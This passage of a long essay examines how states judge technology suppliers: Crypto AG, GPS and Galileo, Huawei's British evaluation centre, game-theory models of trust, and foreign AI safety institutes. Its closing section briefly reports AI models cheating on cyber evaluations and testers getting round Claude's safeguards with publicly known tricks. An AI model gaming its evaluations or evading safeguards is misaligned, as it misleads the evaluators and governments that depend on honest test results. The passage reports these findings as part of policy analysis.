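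The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, but several American allies did, and their alliance with the United States did not protect them from rigged machines. The Washington Post, which obtained the CIA history with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that West German officials were uneasy that the United States wanted to spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

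### Why suspicion did not end the purchases

Some of Crypto AG's customers became suspicious. After the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina believed that someone had been reading its messages. According to the Washington Post's account of the CIA history, the company sent an adviser to Buenos Aires, who said the Americans had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that Argentina's main cipher machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying the company's equipment. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. When the press reported his story after his release, several governments cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran soon resumed its purchases.

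The Swiss authorities had been investigating Crypto AG since the 1970s. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes how the company's former head of research and development went to the federal police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals experts recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and taking it apart, but they did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its user documentation that was consistent with manipulation, but said they could neither prove nor refute the allegation.

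Bühler's case prompted a second investigation. In 1994 the police questioned him and twenty other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe alleged manipulation of machines, and the rest knew only rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed the case in May 1995 without identifying the owners. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known the owners' identity since autumn 1993. When the police asked, it replied that it had no indication of foreign intelligence agencies behind the company. The investigators had done their work properly, according to GPDel, and failed because the intelligence service withheld what it knew.

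The choice was even harder for a customer abroad, which could not interview the company's staff and whose machine might in fact be strong. It was also unclear which other supplier to trust. A fact sheet that Swiss officials gave the parliamentary delegation in 2007 claimed that many manufacturers built weaknesses into devices for certain customers, and that the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* argues that Washington, London and even Moscow systematically attacked the communications of poorer countries. A state without its own cryptographers might therefore replace one compromised machine with another. It might also reason that a machine the Americans could read would still keep out its neighbours, although the historical record does not show how many governments knowingly reasoned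 this way.

### What the 2020 disclosures established

The Washington Post, ZDF and Swiss television published their findings in February 2020. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, the security expert Schneier (2020) pointed out that specialists had long known about the rigged machines and that the documents were the new part. The journalists published only selected passages from the almost hundred-page history. The parliamentary delegation obtained a copy and had no doubt that it was authentic, although it found factual errors in the parts about Switzerland. The history ends in 1995, so it provides no evidence about later years.

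Swiss files filled part of that gap. Swiss intelligence at first gathered technical details about the weak machines so that it could read foreign messages itself. In the early 2000s it secured lasting access to this information with American consent. The delegation concluded that this amounted to cooperation between the two countries' services and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for the company's actions. It considered the arrangement legal but said the service should have told its ministers. According to Swissinfo, the current ministers learned of the affair only in autumn 2019.

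The delegation could not establish whether an earlier minister had known. The CIA history claims that Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on the company's board, told the defence minister Kaspar Villiger who the owners were. Villiger recalled probably talking to Stucky about the company, but not being told about its owners or the operation. Stucky denied knowing that American intelligence owned the company.

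Every check showed that Crypto AG had sold only strong machines to the Swiss authorities. Swiss experts could examine and even influence the designs, and the delegation regarded this skill as inseparable from the ability to break other countries' ciphers. It concluded that Switzerland should buy encryption only from firms that develop and make it in Switzerland, preferably ones with proven Swiss owners. The evidence supports the need for expertise better than the need for a domestic supplier, because Crypto AG was itself domestic and the delegation found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration.

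A domestic supplier also has to stay in business. In 2020 the Swiss government put off decisions on export applications from Crypto AG's successor companies. The delegation complained that the defence ministry had not worked out what would happen to the army if the main exporter went bankrupt, even though army communications projects worth 2.2 billion francs depended on secure encryption.

### GPS: a supplier that announced the interference

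The United States never hid its control of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of military satellites that anyone can use for navigation. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals from at least four satellites take to reach it. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 30 metres.

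GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted military signal and an open civilian one. Early tests showed that the civilian signal was more accurate than the Pentagon had expected, and officials feared that enemies would use it to aim weapons. From March 1990 the US military therefore applied Selective Availability, which varied the timing of the civilian signal to make it less accurate. Civilian receivers could then calculate their position to within about 100 metres 95% of the time. Military receivers had a key that removed the error.

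The Pentagon's deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals was easy to measure, unlike the flaw in a rigged cipher machine. A receiver at a precisely surveyed location could compare its true position with the one GPS gave and broadcast corrections to nearby users. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one American agency was paying to correct errors that another had introduced. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the Pentagon suspended the degradation because it was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones.

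President Clinton had promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability within ten years, and he ended it on 1 May 2000. He said that this would best serve transport safety, science and commerce around the world, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when national security required it. Typical civilian errors fell to 10–20 metres or less. In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. Foreign users now had a better signal, but no contract entitled them to it, and the United States could still deny it to them locally.

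### Why Europe still paid for Galileo

The European Commission had proposed a separate system, Galileo, in February 1999. It argued that transport and other essential services in Europe should not depend on a foreign military system that offered no guarantee of service and accepted no liability for failures. It also wanted European companies to win a share of a fast-growing market, and it forecast more than 100,000 jobs. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without projects like Galileo, Europeans would become vassals of the United States.

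That same month the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to Galileo. One of its planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so American forces could not jam Galileo's signal without harming their own. European governments approved the project anyway in March 2002. In a 2004 agreement with Washington, they accepted a different design for Galileo's open signal, so that it could be jammed in a war zone while the military signals stayed usable. Europe therefore wanted to protect itself against losing GPS in peacetime more than it wanted to be able to defy the United States in a war.

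The Commission first estimated that developing and deploying Galileo would cost a little over €3 billion, and expected private companies to pay two-thirds of the deployment cost. Negotiations with the companies collapsed in 2007, largely over who would bear the risks, and the European Union took over the whole cost. It budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007–13 and about €7 billion for 2014–20. The second sum included the cost of operations and of EGNOS, a smaller European system that corrects GPS signals. Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016.

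The wish for an independent system best explains why Europe insisted on its own satellites. If Europe had distrusted GPS only for its accuracy, the end of Selective Availability should have weakened support for Galileo, and EGNOS would have been a much cheaper remedy. But EGNOS needs GPS to work, so it could not provide that independence. Industrial motives explain much else about Galileo, including the original plan to earn money from users and the long quarrels between governments over which national companies would get the contracts.

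The collapse of private funding helps to separate the desire for commercial gain from the desire for independence. Companies that expected good profits would have accepted more of the risk, so a purely commercial case looks weak after 2007. Yet governments may continue with an unprofitable project to support their aerospace firms as well as to gain independence. France pushed hard for the project, while Britain and the Netherlands, which were closer to Washington, were among the more sceptical governments. This suggests attitudes to American power mattered, but France also had a large space industry. Distrust was a necessary part of the case for Galileo, but there is no good evidence that it would have been enough without the prospect of contracts and jobs.

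Owning the system did not remove every risk. In July 2019 a fault in Galileo's ground equipment interrupted its services for about six days, though most users hardly noticed because their receivers also used GPS. Britain had helped to pay for Galileo, and a British company had built the satellites' navigation payloads, but after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the other members would not give it full access to the encrypted government service. Britain spent tens of millions of pounds studying a system of its own and cancelled the plan in 2020.

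### Huawei in Britain: reading the supplier's code

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose Huawei in 2005 to supply part of its new network. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that officials knew of Huawei's interest in 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold in Britain. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances.

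In 2013 the committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and in 2014 set up an Oversight Board under a senior GCHQ official. Auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's work and reported no major problem. The centre's independence was therefore reasonably well established, but the centre had more trouble with the software.

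Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into the binary code that the equipment runs. Reading the source code is of limited use unless inspectors can show that it produced that binary. They usually do this by rebuilding the software from the same source and comparing the two binaries. Huawei's build process was so complicated and inconsistent that the centre struggled to do this. In 2018 the Oversight Board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to British networks were under control.

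Its 2019 report was harsher. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, the engineers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Every copy needs an update when someone discovers a flaw, so scattered old copies are likely to leave known flaws unfixed. In code that handled messages from outside, the engineers also counted more than 600 uses of memory-copying functions that do not check whether the data will fit, which an attacker can sometimes exploit by sending too much data. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board had not yet seen a credible plan. In 2020 the board reported that the centre had found a vulnerability serious enough to need emergency measures across British networks.

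These findings concern Huawei's competence, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on security, said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. No British authority has published evidence of a deliberate Huawei backdoor in a British network. This does not prove there was none, because the centre could not fully match the source code to the equipment in use. Poor code could also help the Chinese state without a backdoor, since its hackers could look for accidental flaws.

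British officials based their concern about the Chinese state mainly on its laws and past behaviour. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and Britain had publicly blamed Chinese state hackers for attacks on companies. Huawei said it had never been asked to spy and would refuse if asked, but the evaluation centre could not test that promise. In January 2020 the government called Huawei a high-risk vendor, banned it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limited its share of the rest to 35%. At the time, officials thought Britain could manage the risk without removing Huawei altogether.

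### American sanctions and the decision to remove Huawei

In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and that British engineers could no longer be confident of assuring the security of its future 5G equipment. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed. It estimated that the restrictions of January and July together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

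The American rule gave the government a real technical reason to change course, but it was also politically convenient. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled against Huawei's role, American officials had warned that it could affect intelligence sharing, and relations with China were deteriorating over Hong Kong. The bad engineering and the Chinese intelligence law were already known in January, so neither explains the reversal by itself. The public record does not show whether the government would have ordered the removal without the political pressure.

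The US sanctions on Huawei created a risk that no inspection of its existing code could have revealed. British operators had bought Chinese equipment, but its supply also depended on American chip-design software and manufacturing tools. A third government could therefore damage the arrangement without a contract with the operators.

### What inspectors can find

Inspectors are good at finding poor workmanship. They can sometimes find a deliberate weakness too, but they may be unable to tell it from a mistake, as the Swiss experts discovered in 1983. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a weakness if there was one. Let q be the probability of a hidden weakness before the inspection and d the probability that the inspectors would detect it. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is

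q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q],

assuming that they raise no false alarms. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.9, a clean result reduces the risk from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the inspectors have examined the same code that the equipment runs, and that they detect nothing if it is different. Then d falls to 0.45, and the remaining risk is about 12%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Huawei's unreliable build process mattered so much.

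A clean inspection result from another country may be even weaker evidence. Crypto AG sold strong machines to Switzerland, which could check them, and weak machines to countries that mostly could not. A buyer therefore needs evidence about its own equipment. The same problem arises with the backdoors that Chinese officials have alleged in American AI chips. A supplier who can update the software remotely can also add a weakness after the inspectors have finished.

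A buyer trying to predict how a supplier's government will behave has to consider what the law lets that government demand, whether a company could refuse, how the government has treated other customers and what it would lose by interfering. The buyer also has to work out which government could interfere. Crypto AG's customers considered Swiss neutrality when they should have been asking about the US and West German governments. Britain spent a decade studying a Chinese company whose chip supply the United States could cut off.

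## How scholars explain trust between states

Since the 1950s, scholars of international relations have explained in several ways how governments decide whether to rely on one another. Some scholars emphasise shared values or common rules, while others emphasise personal bonds between leaders or gestures that require sacrifice. The nuclear and communications cases above support some of these explanations better than others, but a handful of well-documented cases can't prove any of them.

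### Communities and institutions

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues studied neighbours that had stopped preparing to fight each other. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), they called such a group a security community. Norway and Sweden became one in the years after Norway left their union in 1905. Members can keep separate governments, but Deutsch thought they needed compatible values, an ability to respond to each other's needs without violence, and predictable behaviour. Adler and Barnett (1998) describe three stages in the development of a security community. Something prompts states to cooperate, contact between their societies grows, and finally the states come to trust each other and share an identity.

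Britain and the United States were a security community in 1946, in that neither expected a war with the other, but Congress still cut off Britain's access to nuclear information that year. American intelligence later sold rigged cipher machines to several allies. Membership of a security community is therefore good evidence that a partner won't attack, but weak evidence that it will keep supplying technology or refrain from spying.

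States outside such communities find it harder to trust each other. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that without a world government, even states satisfied with the status quo may fail to reach goals they share. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both end up worse off. Argentina and Brazil were in this position when they built enrichment plants and neither could inspect the other's.

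Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) examined why states kept cooperating over trade, money and oil after American dominance declined. Keohane argued that self-interested governments value institutions for providing information and making agreements easier to reach. He borrowed an argument from the economist George Akerlof about used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, governments that can't tell honest partners from dishonest ones may turn down agreements that would benefit everyone.

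A small example shows how much the speed of information matters. Suppose that two states each earn 3 a year while they cooperate. A state that cheats earns 5 a year until its partner finds out, and from then on each earns 1. Let d be the weight a state gives to next year's earnings relative to this year's. If the partner finds out after one year, the cheat gains 2 once and then loses 2 every year, so honesty pays when

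2 ≤ 2d / (1 − d),

which means d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes n years, dⁿ must be at least 0.5. For two years that requires d of about 0.71, and for five years about 0.87. Slow detection can therefore make cheating attractive even to governments that care a good deal about the future.

Keohane's account fits the contrast between the secret promises Britain and the United States made during the war and the regular inspections ABACC carries out in Argentina and Brazil. It explains less about Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft from Urenco, which was not the policy of any partner government.

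### Making a promise costly

Any government can promise to behave well. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make such a promise believable. A leader can tie their hands by creating a penalty for breaking the promise, for example by making it publicly so that voters will punish a retreat. A leader can also sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

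Real signals often have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning if war comes. In his model, states can still bluff.

The wartime atomic agreements support Fearon's argument about tied hands. Roosevelt and Churchill kept their Hyde Park note secret, so no voter or legislator could punish Truman for departing from it. The cooperation that resumed in 1958 was publicly grounded in American law and has lasted. Huawei's evaluation centre shows a limit of sunk costs as a signal, because a company that wanted to stay in the British market would have had reason to pay for the centre even if the company might one day help Chinese intelligence.

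States can cooperate without trusting each other, so scholars need a way to recognise trust. In *A Conceptualization of Trust in International Relations* (2002), Aaron Hoffman proposed judging it by how much discretion a state gives its partner. A trusting government tends to review the partner's decisions afterwards instead of approving each one beforehand, and accepts broad rules instead of detailed ones. Its leaders' records should also show that they acted because they thought the partner trustworthy. By this standard the Almelo partners had only limited trust in each other, since each had to approve exports in advance.

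In *Building Trust*, Hoffman argues that governments starting a trusting relationship fear domination by their partner and attacks from political opponents at home. Agreements produce trust when they guarantee each government a voice in joint decisions and include concessions that can satisfy its domestic critics. Almelo's unanimity rule guaranteed such a voice. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles studied the smallest European states and found that most preferred hedging to trust. They insisted, for instance, on opt-out clauses or close involvement in how an agreement worked.

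### Kydd's model of reassurance

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its partner being honest. In the book's model, each state is either honest, meaning that it prefers to return cooperation, or an exploiter, which prefers to take advantage of it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assign payoffs to honest states and exploiters. An honest state gets 2 if both states cooperate, 1 if only its partner does, 0 if neither does and −1 if it cooperates alone. An exploiter gets 2 from taking advantage of its partner and 1 from mutual cooperation. Suppose an honest state believes its partner is honest with probability t, and expects honest partners to cooperate and exploiters to defect. Its expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating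 and t from holding back, so cooperating is better when t is above 0.5. This is the same threshold rule as for delegation, with a gain and a loss of 1 each. Two honest states that each see a 0.4 probability that the other is honest will both hold back, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

A gesture that requires a sacrifice can break this deadlock. Suppose an honest partner would gain 10 from being trusted, an exploiter would gain 6, and the gesture means giving up 8. The honest partner would come out 2 ahead and the exploiter would lose 2, so only the honest partner would make the gesture. The same is true of any sacrifice between 6 and 10. If the sacrifice were only 5, both would make the gesture and it would not show which was honest. If it were 11, neither would make it.

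If the gains are reversed, so that the exploiter would gain 10 and the honest partner 6, only the exploiter would give up 8 to make the gesture, and there is no amount that only the honest partner would give up. In Kydd's article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the requirement is that honest states be more willing than exploiters to take risks to win trust. The case of Crypto AG probably did not meet it. A foreign government's confidence in its cipher machine was worth far more to the CIA than the profit an ordinary manufacturer could expect, so the CIA could have justified any gesture of good faith that an honest firm could.

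When a single gesture fails, the partners can divide the project into small steps. Suppose there are five steps, so that an exploiter can take only 2 at a time instead of 10 at once, and each cooperative step earns either type 1.2. An exploiter that cheats at the first step gets 2 and loses the rest of the project. If it cooperates four times and cheats at the last step, it gets 6.8. It therefore cooperates as long as more steps remain. Its partner never has more than one step at risk, but still hasn't found out which type it is dealing with.

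Another solution is a gesture that hurts an exploiter more than an honest partner. An honest state may lose only 2 by admitting inspectors, while one with a secret weapons programme would lose 12. Inspection then distinguishes the two even if the exploiter would gain more from being trusted. Argentina and Brazil had good reason to value access to each other's nuclear plants more than declarations of friendship, even ones that required sacrifice.

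Small first steps can reveal a partner's type too, if they tempt an exploiter to cheat early. Kydd's model has two rounds, and we can write s for the stakes of the first as a multiple of the second. Assume that neither state cooperates in the second round if either has defected in the first. With the payoffs above and t below 0.5, only honest states cooperate in the first round when s lies between

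2t and 2t / (1 − 2t).

If s is below this range, an exploiter does better to behave well at first and cheat when more is at stake, and if s is above it, an honest state won't take the risk. For t = 1/3, the range is about 0.67 to 2. For t = 0.1, it narrows to 0.2 to 0.25, but it never disappears. Kydd concluded that honest states could reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

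Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random, assigned each to be honest or exploitative, and told each how likely the other was to be honest. They then played two rounds for small sums of money. Honest players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of honesty. Pairs of honest players did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

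But when players had been told that the chance of an honest partner was one in three, honest pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Costly gestures worked, but much less well than the model implies. The players were students competing for a dollar, whereas foreign ministries have far more to lose and have intelligence services to help them.

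Argentina and Brazil seem to have followed Kydd's sequence, since modest agreements and visits came before formal inspections. But both countries also moved from military to civilian rule during those years, so it isn't clear how much of the reassurance came from these steps.

### Trust between leaders

Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who persuaded the United States that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist. In December 1988, for instance, he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return, which an expansionist leader would have been unlikely to do.

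Nicholas Wheeler interprets the end of the Cold War differently in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). He thinks leaders often need some trust in each other before a gesture can persuade them, because a suspicious adversary can take almost any concession for a trick. They develop this trust by meeting face to face, as Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan did at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. On this view, Gorbachev's gestures worked partly because Reagan already had a sense of his character.

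Wheeler also studied the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, who met in Lahore in February 1999. Within months, Indian forces discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Accounts differ on how much Sharif had known. The two men's relationship did not restrain the Pakistani army, which overthrew Sharif that October.

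The nuclear cases support a limited version of Wheeler's argument. Macmillan got Polaris from Kennedy at a personal meeting, but Churchill's understanding with Roosevelt ended soon after Roosevelt died. The visits between Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil had a more lasting effect because their governments also built cooperation between officials. Both presidents had left office by the time Argentina and Brazil created ABACC in 1991.

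### Whether a state can know another's intentions

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, doubt that any of this gives a state enough reason to trust another. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argued that great powers can never be certain of one another's intentions and must look after their own security. Leaders can hide their intentions, and even an honest leader may have a hostile successor. Yoder and Haynes describe a further objection to costly signals, the "Goldilocks problem". When states feel threatened, a convincing gesture is too dangerous even for an honest state to make, but when they feel safe, exploiters can make the gesture too.

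Kydd's calculation solves the Goldilocks problem in theory, since some suitable level of stakes always exists, but it does not address the objection that intentions change. In 1975 France had good reason to think the Shah wanted nuclear cooperation, but four years later his government had fallen.

Institutionalists reply that a state can benefit from an agreement without knowing its partner's intentions. In a 1995 exchange with Mearsheimer, Keohane and Lisa Martin argued that governments would hardly invest so much in organisations such as NATO if these made no difference. Institutions can reduce what a hostile successor government could gain and give the other members time to react. The Almelo treaty's notice period, and the duties that outlasted a partner's departure, served this purpose.

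Assuming the worst also carries risks. If Argentina and Brazil had done so, they might have spent decades in a nuclear arms race that neither wanted. The realist warning is most persuasive where one betrayal would do irreversible harm, because notice periods and inspections may come too late to prevent it.

### Leverage from dependence

A partner's incentives can change even if its leaders and intentions stay the same. One example is what economists call the hold-up problem, which Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed in 1978. Once a buyer has invested in something that is useful only with one supplier, that supplier can demand better terms for itself.

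Suppose a state spends 100 on computer systems designed for one foreign supplier. It expects them to produce services worth 150, and the supplier has agreed to a fee of 30, so the state expects to gain 20. If the deal ended, the systems would be worth only 40 in other uses. Once the state has spent the 100, it is therefore better off paying any fee below 110 than leaving. At a fee of 110, it would lose 60 overall, the same as if it left. A state that foresees such a fee increase may refuse to invest, and then both sides lose a profitable deal. If the systems were worth 100 in other uses, the highest fee the state would accept would be 50.

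Britain came close to this position when it built submarines around American missiles, though hosting the American submarine base at Holy Loch gave Britain some leverage in return. Foreign investors face the problem too. Raymond Vernon observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that mining companies could negotiate good terms before they dug a mine, but the host government had more bargaining power once the mine was there. Iran was in a similar position after it lent money to France.

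Investment tied to a partnership can also build trust. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers companies that spend money because their government has promised to cooperate with another state. A leader who secretly intends to break the promise will not want those companies to waste their money, so making the promise is some evidence of the leader's intentions. The effect weakens when markets work badly.

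Hold-up concerns two partners, but some states have leverage over a whole network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that globalisation does not spread power widely. New users tend to join the network that already connects them to the most people, so a few hubs end up handling much of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that such a position brings.

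Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon" effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the "chokepoint" effect. They illustrate both with SWIFT, a Belgian-based service that banks use to send payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure over Iran's nuclear programme. The internet gave the US government similar opportunities for surveillance, but American institutions and norms made it harder to use the internet as a chokepoint.

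The two effects can conflict, because a state that cuts users off drives them to networks it can't watch. Crypto AG was useful to American intelligence only while customers kept buying its machines. It fits the theory only loosely, because the company wasn't really a hub and its owners' power came from secrecy. The American rule that cut off Huawei's chips in 2020 fits much better, because export-control law let officials exploit foreign factories' dependence on American technology. Galileo supports the further expectation that states will pay for alternatives, since Europe committed itself to the project although Washington had never cut off its access to GPS. A dependent state still can't tell from any of this how likely a supplier is to use its position.

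### How often allies keep their promises

The best statistics on broken promises between states come from military alliances. Earlier studies suggested that allies joined their partners in war only about 25% of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and that many don't require anyone to fight. They checked whether each ally did what its own treaty required when a war broke out, so an ally that had promised neutrality kept its word by staying out. They found that states honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time in alliances between 1816 and 1944.

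Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, updated the data and extended them to 2003. They found that states honoured only 50% of their alliance commitments overall, and that the rate fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterwards. States honoured 78% of neutrality agreements but only 41% of defence pacts, in which they had promised to help a partner under attack.

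These figures describe only alliances that were tested by war. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, notes in a 2023 report that states form defensive alliances partly to deter attacks, and alliances that succeed in this are not counted. Suppose that 80 out of 100 alliances are firm and would hold 90% of the time, while the other 20 are weak and would hold 20% of the time. If enemies attack 5% of the firm alliances and half of the weak ones, four firm and ten weak alliances would be tested. Allies would honour about 40% of those tested commitments, compared with an average reliability of 76% across all 100 alliances.

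The bias can also make a group of states look more reliable than they are. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like reliable allies largely because they tend to live in peaceful regions, where nobody asks them to keep their promises. Leaders who expect to break a treaty may also never sign it, which would make the states that do sign look more reliable than average.

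A government can't simply use 75% or 50% as the probability that a technology supplier will perform. A state that helps an ally in a war may lose thousands of lives, whereas a supplier that keeps selling chips usually earns money, so the supplier should have less reason to default. But cutting off a customer also does a supplier much less harm than fighting a war would, so the temptation arises more often. Knowing when allies default may be more useful than knowing the average rate. Leeds's follow-up study, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that violations were more likely when a state's power or its domestic political institutions had changed since it signed. Major powers were also more likely to default, probably because breaking a treaty does them less harm.

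*International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states that doubt a partner spread the risk by forming alliances with several countries at once. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* shows that a partner's reliability also affects how precise a treaty is and how closely it integrates the allies. A detailed agreement with strong joint bodies may therefore be a response to distrust, so it is risky to judge such provisions simply by whether states that have them keep their word more often than states that don't.

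## Relying on another country's AI safety institute, 2023–2026

Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, because most lack the specialists and hardly any can get a model before its developer releases it. The rest rely on a handful of foreign bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain has the specialists but depends on American companies for the models, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those companies to delay Britain's access.

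### What the testers do for others

Developers usually give testers a private connection to an unreleased model but keep the weights. Testers with early access can find problems while the developer can still fix them. Everyone else must wait for the release, and some models are never released to the public. Anthropic limited its Mythos models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems, to selected organisations, so most governments could learn about them only from the few testers with access.

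The testers also decide which dangers to look for, what tools to give the model and when to stop, and each choice can change the result. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a British warning that tests run on a small computing budget can understate what a model can do. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

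OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous, so testers have good reason to tell the developer first and keep the details from everyone else. But a foreign government that relies on the testers may not know that they have found something. When asked in Parliament which American developers had given the British institute early access, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

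In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (April 2026), ministers told business leaders that they had to change how they responded to cyber threats, citing the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than other models. The institute had measured what the model could do under test conditions, but how much a company should worry also depends on its own defences. A foreign ministry that passes on the warning is therefore trusting British ministers' judgement as well as the institute's test.

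### From Bletchley to CAISI

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, where several developers made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week.

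In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the memorandum's aims as joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and exchanges of experts. The memorandum could not oblige a company to supply a model, so the American institute made separate voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. In late 2024 the two institutes ran their first joint tests before release, on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Each institute tested the models separately, and they published the results together. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

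Other governments wanted to take part, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to link their institutes in an international network. It first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In a trial exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Because it is an open-weight model, they did not need the developer's permission for each test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. That number is probably too high, since Australia, for one, joined the network before it had an institute.

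The two leading institutes then changed their names and some of their purposes. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and told the institute to focus on serious threats such as cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons, leaving aside bias and free speech. The older concern about models acting on their own remained. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in a letter that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

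The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. It kept the voluntary testing agreements, but its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI has since tested several Chinese models and found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. American models also lead in other rankings, so this result is not evidence of bias. Still, a third country should know that the American testers work for a department that wants American AI to win customers abroad.

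In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes technical work that governments can share without agreeing on how to regulate AI, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

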